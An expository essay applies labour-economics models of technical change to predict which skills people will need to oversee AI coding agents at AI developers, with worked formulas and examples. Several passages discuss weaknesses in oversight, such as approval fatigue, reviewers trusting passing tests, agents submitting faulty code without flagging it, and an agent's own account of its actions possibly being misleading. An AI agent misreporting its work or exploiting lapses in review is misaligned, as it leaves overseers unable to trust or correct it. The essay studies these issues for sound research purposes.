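# Skill-biased technical change and the task-based framework as predictors of the human skills needed to oversee AI agents

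## What overseeing a deployed AI model involves

Overseeing an AI model means supervising, auditing and correcting it after its developer has put it into use. At AI developers, that model is increasingly an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human direction between steps.

Labour economists use two models to explain how technology changes the demand for human skills. In the older one, skill-biased technical change, new technology makes more skilled workers more productive relative to less skilled ones, which raises their relative pay. In the task-based framework of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, output comes from many separate tasks, each done by people or machines, and technology changes which tasks go to each. Economists developed both models to explain wages and jobs across whole economies. The people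 who oversee AI agents at the companies that make them are a small and unusual group, and it is an open question whether either model can predict which parts of their work people will still do and what those people will need to know.

### Six tasks

A team at an AI developer might be responsible for a coding agent that maintains part of the company's chat service. One morning the team passes the agent a complaint that the button for exporting conversations has stopped working for some users. The agent searches the code, finds a likely fault, rewrites forty lines across three files, runs the existing tests and proposes the change. If the team accepts it, customers are using the new code by the afternoon. The team has to explain why if that code sends one customer's conversation to another.

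*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. For the coding agent, monitoring and intervening involve six tasks that require different knowledge.

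Someone has to specify what the agent should do. The instruction "Fix the export button" leaves out most of what matters, such as which users and file formats the fix should cover, that no user's data may leave their own account, and that the agent may not weaken the login code. Writing this down takes knowledge of the product and its customers, and some sense of how an agent can follow an instruction literally and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of work inside the company that makes the Claude models, describes engineers giving Claude an underspecified problem and Claude finding a method, while people still supply the goal. It also describes large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

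Someone has to review the output by reading the forty lines and deciding whether to accept them. The reviewer must be able to read code, know what the rest of the system requires of it, and judge whether it is correct without a reference solution. People don't always review this carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct once it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). In the export case, the tests might all pass only because nobody had written one for conversations crossing between accounts.

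A person monitoring the agent live needs to know what normal behaviour looks like and stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces reasoning, tool calls, plans and messages to other components faster than a person can follow them. The agent also interrupts with requests for permission, and after enough of these, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

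The team also designs tests and audits, such as planting faults before release or closely reviewing a weekly sample of accepted changes. This takes some statistics and a lot of imagination about what could go wrong. An agent can take too many different sequences of actions to list beforehand, and testing many-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers, so the designer always has to choose what to leave untested.

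When something goes wrong, someone must diagnose it, which requires knowledge of the whole system and its history. Agents are already good at part of this job. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the live incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the same work would take a person two to three days. Diagnosis is harder when the agent itself caused the problem, because it can be impossible to establish why it chose a particular tool or changed its plan, and its own account of what it did may be misleading.

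Correction comes last, and it can be as small as reversing the change to the export button or as large as retraining the model. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which people stop or override single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study the system's aggregate behaviour and then redesign or retrain it. They add a compliance layer for enforcing contracts and regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. Overseers at every level need both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to take it, so an engineer who spots the leak but has no authority to halt the release is not providing oversight.

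### Execution and evaluation

A simpler division applies across all six tasks. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the Texas A&M economist Li Gan separates producing a first version of an output (execution) from judging whether that output is correct and fit for use (evaluation). Execution includes writing code, drafting a report and calculating an estimate, while evaluation includes diagnosing, auditing, reviewing and approving.

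Oversight mixes evaluation with execution, and so does the rest of an engineer's job. A reviewer who doubts a line of code writes a short script to see what it does. An audit designer decides which failures would matter most, then writes the test code. Correcting a fault means writing a patch, which somebody must then evaluate. Engineers who write code by hand also evaluate it constantly. Evaluation and execution use the same knowledge of the system, so an employer gains little by assigning them to different people as long as humans do both.

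The division between evaluation and execution is easy to confuse with the divisions between routine and non-routine work and between tasks machines can and cannot do. Evaluation can be routine, such as comparing a form with a checklist, and execution can be far from routine, such as inventing an algorithm. Gan, who also developed a measure of this division for the tasks of American occupations, notes that a task AI can do may still require a human verdict, while a task that is purely execution may be beyond AI because it requires manual work.

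If agents take over execution, they take over part of each of the six tasks. Predictions about the overseer's job therefore need to allow for its content changing even if no employer tries to automate oversight.

### How far agents had taken over by late 2026

At the leading developers, agents do most of the execution in software. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because lines of code measure only quantity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before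 June the agents' total had been below the human one. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google in April, up from half the previous autumn, with engineers still approving the results.

It is harder to tell how much evaluation has moved. People at OpenAI set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Staff at Anthropic correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most open-ended problems. This could be because the agents are better or because reviewers are less attentive. It is impossible to tell which from the company's figures, because another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded and counts it as a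 success only if it needed no corrections. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists how well agents' actions are overseen as one of three quantities for the public to track.

There are few outside checks on these accounts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate does not cover the work of specifying the tasks. Readers also cannot fully retrace the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the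 evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Much of the research on how people work with agents covers software engineers in general, and its results may not apply to AI laboratories. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. That figure is well below Google's or Anthropic's and uses a looser definition. Anthropic researchers analysed a larger sample, about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent by some 235,000 people, but these were also general users. Laboratory staff work with models before anyone else does and use them heavily. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day at the company's list prices. Findings about how people read unfamiliar code probably apply to laboratory staff too, but findings about hiring, or about how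 much of a job is left to do, are less likely to.

### The economic ideas

In economics, a task is a unit of work that contributes to some output, such as reviewing one code change. Labour is work that people do. Capital is the equipment used alongside workers or in their place, including an AI agent and the computers it runs on. The labour share is the fraction of the value of output paid to workers. If a team produces $100 of output and $60 of that goes to salaries, the labour share is 60%.

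Comparative advantage is the idea that people most often get wrong, because a producer who is worse at every task can still have a comparative advantage in one. Suppose an agent writes a fix in 5 minutes and reviews one in 10, while an engineer needs 4 hours to write and 1 hour to review. The agent is faster at both, but in the time it takes to review one fix it could write two, while the engineer could write only a quarter of one. If agent time is limited and the reviews are equally good, the engineer should review and the agent should write. Anthropic uses the same term for what its staff still contribute, which is judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust, and adds "for now". Comparative advantage determines how to divide the work, but it does not guarantee good pay, and it shifts whenever the agent improves at one task more than at another.

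The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If agent time becomes 10% cheaper relative to engineers' time and firms use 20% more of it per hour of engineering, the elasticity is about 2. As agents get cheaper, their share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1, but the human share rises if it is below 1, because people remain hard to replace.

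Gan puts these pieces together in a small model. The human labour that a job needs per unit of output is

H = e·s + (1 − e)·r

where e is the fraction of the job's tasks that are execution, s is the human labour that each execution task still needs, and r is the fraction of evaluation labour that stays human. When AI capability rises by 1%, s falls by σ(1 − ψ)%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution and ψ is the human share of the cost of execution. With σ at 2 and people accounting for half the cost, that is a fall of 1%. Once they account for only a tenth of it, the same improvement removes 1.8% of the human execution that is left.

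If s is 1, r is 0.5 and human execution falls by 10%, a job that is 60% execution loses 7.5% of its labour, and a job that is 40% execution loses 5.7%. Jobs heavy in evaluation lose less, partly because Gan assumes that r stays above zero however capable AI becomes. Gan's reason is that people cannot fully delegate certification, liability and the ownership of a judgement. The calculation also holds output fixed, although a company may well produce far more code when execution is cheap, and all of it would need checking.

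Economists and AI researchers disagree about how r will change and who will be able to supply the labour behind it. Some apply skill-biased technical change directly and expect agents to raise the value of expert skill, so that the people who already understand the systems best gain the most. Others see oversight as a new task, like those created by earlier automation, and expect it to go to people because they have a comparative advantage in it. A third group expects checking to become the scarce input, since agents make first versions almost free while human attention stays limited. More pessimistic writers, including Mitchell and colleagues, draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skills they need when it fails. A final group expects developers to automate the six tasks one by one, wherever a model can do the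 task more cheaply than a person.

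## The case that agents raise the value of expert skill

Skill-biased technical change gives experienced engineers the most hopeful forecast. On this view, an agent is a powerful tool, and tools are worth most to people who already know what good work looks like. An engineer who understands the chat service can direct ten agents and spot the one bad change among ten, while a newcomer directing the same agents needs somebody else to check every change. If this is right, agents will widen the pay gap between experienced engineers and newcomers, and developers will compete for the few people who can oversee agents well.

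### The race between education and technology

In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the pay of educated workers as the outcome of a race between new technology, which raises demand for them, and education, which raises their supply. Their pay rises relative to everyone else's when demand grows faster than supply, and falls when it grows more slowly.

Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, set out the standard formal version. It has two groups of workers who are imperfect substitutes. H is the supply of high-skilled labour and L the supply of low-skilled labour, while AH and AL measure how productive technology makes each group. Output is

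Y = [(AL·L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AH·H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between the two groups of workers. If employers pay each group what its last hour of work adds to output, the ratio of the two wages, wH and wL, follows from

ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ)·ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ)·ln(H/L)

Increasing the supply of high-skilled workers always lowers their relative pay, but the effect of technology depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between high- and low-skilled workers. When experts become twice as productive, each one does more, but expert work also becomes more plentiful. If σ is above 1, firms can shift enough work to experts to absorb the extra, and experts' relative pay rises. If σ is below 1, firms can't use all the extra expert work without more work from low-skilled workers, so experts' relative pay falls.

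Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, fitted the equation to 25 years of American wages. They combined 320 groups of workers into college and high-school "equivalents", counting someone with a few years of college, for example, as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate. Nobody can observe AH/AL directly, so they assumed that relative demand grew along a straight line, and they estimated

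ln(wH/wL) = −0.709·ln(H/L) + 0.033·(years) + constant

The 0.709 is 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41. The 0.033 means that graduates' relative pay would have risen by about 3.3% a year if their relative supply had not changed. That supply grew by about 4.5% a year, enough to offset almost all of the rise over the whole period. Within that period, graduate numbers grew unusually fast in the 1970s and the college premium fell, then supply growth slowed in the 1980s and the premium rose sharply.

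Suppose agents double the productivity of expert overseers relative to other technical staff, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, is 1.41. The experts' relative pay rises by 0.291 × 0.693 = 0.202 in logs, or about 22%. If the relative supply of experts then grows by 10%, their relative pay falls by 0.068 in logs, about a third of the gain, which leaves them 14% ahead. A rise of about 33% in relative supply would cancel the gain. With σ at 0.5, the same doubling of productivity would halve experts' relative pay, and with σ at 4 it would raise it by 68%.

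The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, and Katz and Murphy were sceptical of estimating it from 25 yearly observations that are not independent. They showed that quite different values fit the same wages if one assumes a different history of demand. Their estimate of 1.41 also describes college and high-school workers across the whole American economy, which is a poor match for an AI laboratory full of graduates. A closer comparison might be between experienced and inexperienced workers. Katz and Murphy ran a similar regression comparing men with 26 to 35 years of experience to men with 1 to 5, and their coefficient of −0.342 implies an elasticity near 2.9. At that value, doubling experts' relative productivity raises their relative pay by 58%. But this regression did not capture the sharp rise in the experience premium in the 1980s, and years in a job are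 only a rough guide to whether someone knows how a language model fails.

### What the wage data could not settle

David Card and John DiNardo objected in 2002 that the timing was wrong. American wage inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s and levelled off in the 1990s, although computers kept improving and spreading. Card and DiNardo put more weight on the minimum wage, which had lost much of its real value in the 1980s. Supporters of the model replied that growth in the supply of graduates had slowed just when their wage premium began to rise sharply, and that the minimum wage cannot explain why top earners kept pulling away from middle earners in the 1990s.

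That answer is fair for the top half of the distribution, but the method still has a weakness. Katz and Murphy inferred the growth in demand from wages, and the shifts between industries and occupations that they could measure accounted for only about a third of it. Anything else that raises experts' pay will therefore look like skill bias. If a few rich companies bid against each other for the same researchers, salaries at AI developers will be high whether or not agents make expert overseers more productive.

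The estimates also imply very large changes in productivity. At σ = 1.41, a drift of 3.3% a year in relative pay means that graduates' relative productivity grew by about 11% a year. Such fast growth is hard to believe, which is one reason Acemoglu and Restrepo prefer to model technology as a reallocation of tasks.

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied what computers did at work. Computers followed explicit rules, so they replaced people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping, while making people who solved non-routine problems more productive. This explains the rising demand for graduates without assuming that technology favours education as such. The same reasoning seems to favour people who oversee AI agents, since diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is among the least routine kinds of office work.

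Language models have weakened that protection. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that programmers used to have to specify every step, so software could not do tasks that people can do but cannot explain. Current AI learns from examples and can pick up such tacit knowledge. The software of the 1990s could not reproduce an experienced reviewer's feeling that a change looks wrong, but an agent trained on millions of reviews may be able to.

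Among the facts the two-group model fails to explain, Acemoglu and Autor list falling real wages for some groups and the growth of employment in high-skill and low-skill occupations at the expense of the middle. In the model, when σ is above 1, making experts more productive widens the wage gap but raises the wages of both groups, and with only two groups there is no middle to shrink. Economists built the model to track relative pay between two broad groups, and it arguably does this tolerably well, but this doesn't help a junior engineer who wants to know whether there will be a job at all.

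### Which part of the job the agent takes

In modern versions of the view, a technology need not favour the same kind of worker everywhere. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a particular job.

In their model, workers differ in expertise, and each can do any task up to their own level but none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. If software automates the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, produce more and earn more, and fewer people qualify. Automating the hard tasks lets more people do the job, and pay drops even though each worker produces more.

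Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but pay in the two occupations moved in opposite directions. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 in real terms, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number nearly tripled, to 1.48 million.

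To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay or education. They scored each task by the words in its official description, treating words that are rare in ordinary English and concentrated in particular fields as signs of expertise. They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which had appeared. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise went with an 18% rise in wages. Employment moved the other way. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out the predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

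| | Agent takes expert tasks | Agent takes inexpert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | rises | rises |
| Average expertise required | falls | rises |
| Employment | rises | flat or falls |
| Wages | flat or fall | rise |

Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk got through more work and customers did not want enough extra accounting to keep them all busy. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. A developer might likewise employ fewer overseers either because few people are good enough or because a handful can cover all the work, and it should worry about training more only in the first case.

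The same task can be routine for one person and the most skilled work another can do. Autor and Thompson expect coding assistants to relieve senior engineers of boilerplate and simple debugging, leaving them with architecture and hard problems, so their productivity and probably their pay will rise. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part of the job. Once AI does it, the framework predicts lower entry-level pay and possibly more jobs, because people who know what they want to build can enter the field without deep technical skill.

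Their example, however, is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a person types. By late 2026, agents were doing work that senior engineers would have counted as expert, such as the two-hour diagnosis of crashing training jobs that Anthropic described. As agents take over more such work, senior engineers move into the middle column of the table, where more people can do the remaining work and pay stagnates. The framework supports the case that agents raise the value of expert skill only while agents take over the easier part of the expert's job.

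Who gains also depends on whether the same workers do both the routine and the expert tasks. Accounting clerks gained because the people who used to do the bookkeeping also did the problem-solving. If a developer can send only the hard reviews to a few specialists, the remaining staff do not become more expert, and most of the gain goes to the specialists.

### Experts who handle the exceptions

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School in Barcelona, model a firm that works this way in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023, revised 2025). Each job brings a problem of unknown difficulty, and a worker solves it if they know enough. If they don't, they can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, a "solver", which takes some of the solver's time. This lets knowledgeable people avoid routine work and spend their time on exceptions. Ide and Talamàs then add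 AI agents that firms can rent. The agents all have the same level of knowledge and can do whatever a person with that knowledge could do.

Write a for the share of problems an agent can solve, z for the share the expert can solve, and h for the time each request takes, as a fraction of the time needed to do a whole job. One expert can then support 1/(h(1 − a)) agents and earns

w = (z − a) / (h(1 − a))

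Suppose that h is 0.5, that agents solve 80% of problems and that the expert solves 95%. The expert can support ten agents, which together send the expert two problems. The team completes 9.5 jobs, renting the agents costs the equivalent of 8, and the expert keeps 1.5. Working alone, the expert would complete 0.95. An expert who can solve 99% of problems keeps 1.9, so four extra percentage points of knowledge add 27% to pay. This is a strong argument for expert skill, because a team of agents multiplies the effect of small differences in knowledge.

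Ide and Talamàs find that introducing autonomous agents always benefits the most knowledgeable people, provided that asking for help is easy enough and the agents cannot solve every problem. People who know exactly as much as the agents always lose. The least knowledgeable lose when agents are basic and gain when agents are good enough to help them.

Experts gain when agents arrive, but the same formula implies that their advantage shrinks as agents get better. For the expert who solves 99% of problems, pay falls from 1.9 to 1.8 when agents go from solving 80% to 90%, and to 1.6 when they reach 95%. Pay falls because the expert adds less to each agent, even though each expert can support more of them.

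In *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026), Ide and Talamàs drop the assumption that knowledge has one dimension, so an agent can be better than a person at some things and worse at others. In their model, agents try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. An expert's pay equals the probability that the expert solves a problem given that the agent has failed.

Suppose agents fail on 200 of every 1,000 problems, and an expert could solve 120 of those. Each attempt by the expert is then worth 0.6 of a solved problem. A new model solves 60 of the 200. If the expert could have solved only 10 of those 60, 110 of the remaining 140 are solvable, and the value of an attempt rises to 0.79. If the expert could have solved 40 of them, 80 of the remaining 140 are solvable, and the value falls to 0.57. Better agents raise expert pay when they solve a larger share of the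 problems the expert can't solve than of the problems the expert can.

An overseer who knows the few areas where agents fail and people do not can be very valuable, while one who excels only at what the agent also does well adds very little. The premium therefore comes from this specific knowledge rather than from general ability, and specialists can lose most of their value when a single model release fixes those failures.

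Both models are limited as guides to oversight because they assume that computing is plentiful and human time is scarce. Under those assumptions, people collect the gain from working with AI. If computing is the bottleneck, which is possible given how heavily AI developers spend on it, its owners collect the gain instead.

The more serious problem is that both models assume an agent knows when it has failed and asks for help. The agent that repaired the export button would have submitted its leaking code without asking anyone. The models describe well what happens to people who receive flagged exceptions, but they are much less useful for understanding reviewers and auditors, who must find failures that nobody has flagged.

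### Why novices gained most from assistants

The best-known early evidence suggested that AI reduces the value of expertise. In a study first circulated in 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined customer support at a Fortune 500 company where an AI assistant advised staff during customer conversations. Less skilled staff became significantly more productive, while experienced staff barely changed. In the wage equation, AL rose relative to AH, which should narrow the pay gap when σ is above 1. Autor and Thompson interpret the result as the assistant speeding up novices' progress to mastery.

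Ide and Talamàs reconcile this with their own results by separating assistants from agents. An assistant that can only give advice benefits novices most, because it gives them cheap help with hard problems without competing for their routine work. An agent that can do the work alone competes with novices and gives experts a team. This account is plausible, but the early experiments were not designed to test it, and Ide and Talamàs call for studies that estimate the two effects separately.

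Later studies have made the novices' advantage look narrower. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments and classed a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of four features: knowledge required, unclear goals, dependence on other tasks, and context needed. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, but results on complex tasks were mixed, with low-skilled workers gaining more in some studies and high-skilled workers in others. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. Reviewing an agent's change to a live service needs specialist knowledge, a lot of context and an understanding of the surrounding code, so the results for complex tasks are the relevant ones.

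Some of the novices' gains may not reflect skill. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that workers in these experiments sometimes handed in the AI's output unchanged. This raises measured productivity, but an overseer who did the same would provide no oversight. Workers gained more from AI when they already knew the project and judged their own abilities accurately, both of which are desirable in a reviewer.

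Some evidence also suggests that people's contribution is shrinking at every level of skill. Ide and Talamàs discuss a 2025 experiment by Merali, in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, management and data-analysis tasks with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models did better on their own, but people using them did not do much better than people using smaller ones. Ide and Talamàs warn against reading this as a fall in the value of human work, because the average over all tasks includes many that a firm would never pass to a person. Still, Autor and Thompson recall that teams of humans and computers were better at chess than either alone for only a short time. If oversight follows the same pattern, expert skill will be very valuable for a few years and then lose most of that value.

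### Predictions for the six tasks

The prediction is clearest for the skill of specifying what an agent should do. Agents turn a specification into code with little human effort, so each specification directs far more work than before, and far more is wasted if it is bad. Knowledge of the product and its customers becomes more valuable, while fluency in a programming language matters less, so some of the people best at writing specifications may never have been strong programmers.

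Reviewing will probably become a job for fewer, better-paid people. Agents can already catch formatting errors and obvious bugs, which leaves reviewers to find subtle faults, such as data leaking between accounts. Someone who could usefully review a colleague's code in 2022 may no longer be skilled enough to do the job. This prediction depends on experts succeeding where agents fail, and on experts noticing failures that look like successes.

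Much of live monitoring is watching for something to happen, which takes little expertise. If software does the watching and passes on the unusual cases, a few specialists could cover many agents, as in Ide and Talamàs's model, and developers would need hardly anyone to watch. The specialists' pay would depend on how many of the unusual cases they can resolve.

The view predicts that people who design tests and audits will earn a premium for knowing how agents fail. Agents will write the test code, since that is execution. Choosing which failures to look for takes experience of past ones, and an auditor with the same blind spots as the agent won't catch what it misses. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the premium should go to people who work with each new model as it appears.

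The case is weakest for diagnosis. Finding the cause of an obscure crash used to be among an engineer's most expert tasks, and agents now do some of this work. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, that should open ordinary diagnosis to less expert staff and lower what it pays. But experts may be worth more than ever for diagnosing failures that agents cannot trace, including some that agents caused.

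The skill needed to make a correction depends on its size. Agents can write and test a small patch, so people need less skill to make one. But redesigning a system or retraining a model after repeated failures still requires people who understand the whole system or model, and each of their decisions now affects far more automated work.

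## The case that oversight is a new task for people

In skill-biased technical change, agents are tools that make some people more productive than others. But agents also take whole tasks away from people, and Acemoglu and Restrepo built the task-based framework to explain the effects. Machines have been taking over human tasks since the mechanisation of spinning and weaving. If nothing else had changed, people would by now be confined to a small and shrinking set of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this didn't happen because other technologies kept creating tasks that people do better than machines. While 19th-century machines displaced artisans and farm workers, employers began hiring machinists, repairmen and office clerks. Optimists about AI can point to oversight as the next example, since supervising AI agents is a new task.

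### How the model works

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a line of tasks. Each task has a position z between N−1 and N, so the line always has length 1, and people's comparative advantage over machines increases with z. For a software team, running an existing set of tests might be near the bottom, and deciding whether a feature is safe to release might be near the top. Machines can do the tasks up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks above it. Automation raises I, while creating new tasks for people raises N. The equations below come from Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2018) draft of the same title.

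The amount of task z that gets done is

Y(z) = AL·γL(z)·l(z) + AK·γK(z)·k(z) for tasks up to I

Y(z) = AL·γL(z)·l(z) for tasks above I

where l(z) and k(z) are the labour and capital that the firm assigns to the task. AL and AK now measure how productive labour and capital are in general, and γL(z) and γK(z) measure how productive they are at task z in particular. The plus sign in the first line means that a machine can fully replace a person at any task below the threshold, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines are cheaper at every task they can do, and that firms gain by adopting new human tasks as soon as they appear.

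Total output combines all the tasks from N−1 to N:

Y = [∫ Y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is low, a team can't make up for missing tests by writing more code.

The importance of human tasks in production is the labour task content, Γ:

Γ = ∫[I to N] γL(z)^(σ−1) dz / (∫[N−1 to I] γK(z)^(σ−1) dz + ∫[I to N] γL(z)^(σ−1) dz)

With a wage of W and a cost of capital of R, the labour share is

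sL = Γ·(W/AL)^(1−σ) / ((1−Γ)·(R/AK)^(1−σ) + Γ·(W/AL)^(1−σ))

When σ is 1, both formulas reduce to N − I, which is simply the length of the line that people cover.

The wage bill is output multiplied by the labour share, so anything that changes the wage bill must work through one or the other. Automation raises output, because machines do the newly automated tasks more cheaply, and this increases demand for people in the tasks that remain. That is the productivity effect. Automation also leaves people with fewer tasks, which lowers the labour share, and this is the displacement effect. If the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed, a small rise in I changes the log of the wage bill by

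∂lnY/∂I + (1/σ)·((1−sL)/(1−Γ))·(∂lnΓ/∂I)

The first term is positive and the second is negative, so the wage bill can rise or fall. For new tasks, N replaces I in the formula and both terms are positive, with the second now being the reinstatement effect. In this model, new tasks therefore always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation can raise or lower it but always lowers the labour share.

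In the task-based framework, a technology that only makes people better at tasks they already do doesn't change I or N. This is the framework's main difference from skill-biased technical change. Doubling an engineer's productivity at review might produce as many reviewed changes as handing review to an agent, but only handing it over removes a task from the engineer's job.

### A worked example

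Suppose σ is 1, and a software team starts with N at 1 and I at 0.2. Machines do 20% of the tasks and people do 80%, so if output is worth 100, the wage bill is 80. Coding agents then raise I to 0.5. People keep half of the tasks, and if output rises to 150, the wage bill falls to 75. Suppose also that overseeing the agents creates new tasks, which raise N to 1.1. The line then runs from 0.1 to 1.1, and people do everything above 0.5, which is 60% of the tasks. If output stays at 150, the wage bill rises to 90.

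The 150 is an assumption, and the outcome depends heavily on it:

| | Labour share | Wage bill if output reaches 150 | Wage bill if output reaches 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, no new tasks | 50% | 75 | 60 |
| Agents, and oversight replaces old tasks | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Agents, and oversight adds to old tasks | 55% | 82 | 65 |

If output reaches only 120, the new tasks don't bring the wage bill back to 80. The model also assumes that every new task replaces an old one at the bottom of the line. Acemoglu and Restrepo chose this assumption for simplicity and show that the general results are similar without it. But oversight doesn't obviously replace an old task, so the last row extends the line to run from 0 to 1.1. People then do 0.6 out of 1.1, and most of the gain from the new tasks disappears.

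How much output rises depends on how much money the machines save. If cL is the cost of having a person do the task at the threshold and cK is the cost of having a machine do it, then with σ at 1, the effect of a small step of automation on the log of the wage bill simplifies to ln(cL/cK) − 1/Γ per unit of I. When people do 80% of tasks, the wage bill rises only if the machine costs less than about 29% of what a person costs, and that threshold falls to about 14% when people do half of them. In the example, output of 150 would require agents to do the newly automated tasks at roughly a quarter of the human cost, on average.

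Mediocre machines are therefore a greater threat to total labour demand than excellent ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call them "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save too little to expand output by much. A coding agent that needs expensive computing and produces a lot of work that has to be redone may be closer to so-so than one would guess from the number of lines it writes.

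### What "enhancement" means

Some later writers sum up the task-based framework as enhancement, displacement and reinstatement. Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) credit all three ideas to Acemoglu and Restrepo in *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, a study of job postings, but only displacement keeps roughly its original meaning.

Gulati and colleagues use "enhancement" to mean technology that increases the value of human work, such as analytics software that helps an analyst find deeper insights. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model has no such term. If the software made people better at their existing tasks in general, it would count as labour-augmenting technology, a rise in AL, and would raise the demand for labour partly through the productivity effect. That effect differs from enhancement because it follows from any technology that raises output, including automation,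 and can benefit people whose own work the technology hasn't changed. For example, a reviewer who reads code no faster than in 2022 gains from the productivity effect if code becomes cheaper to produce and the company therefore builds and reviews much more of it.

The change to reinstatement matters more for oversight. Gulati and colleagues say that reinstatement happens when automation frees up human effort. Their example is computer-aided design, which automated drafting and let designers concentrate on concepts. But designers had always worked on concepts, so in the original model N has not moved and nothing has been reinstated. Likewise, an engineer who stops writing code and reviews it instead has not taken up a new task, because engineers were reviewing each other's code long before agents existed. To count as reinstatement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, oversight has to include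 work that nobody did before.

### Whether new tasks have kept up with automation

Nobody can observe I or N directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate their movements from changes in the labour share of each American industry, after removing the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain. They count an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so new tasks almost exactly made up for automation. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%, leaving a gap of 0.35% a year, or about 10% over the three decades.

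To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industry does not automate and add new tasks at the same time. When an industry does both, their method measures only the difference and understates each effect. AI developers are very likely doing both. In the worked example, where agents took over 30% of the tasks and oversight added 10%, the method would record 20% displacement and no new tasks. The national figures are still good evidence that the balance turned against labour after 1987. World Economic Forum (2020) reports a later study, co-authored by Acemoglu, which also found that from 1987 jobs lost to automation were no longer matched by an equal number of new opportunities.

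New job titles are more direct evidence of new tasks. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, linked eight decades of new titles to census records and patents, and found that most Americans now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Innovations that complement what an occupation produces lead to new work, while innovations that automate its tasks slow the creation of new work. The same occupations tend to see both. *New Frontiers* also reports that the harm automation does to labour demand has grown over the past four decades, while the benefit from complementary innovations has not.

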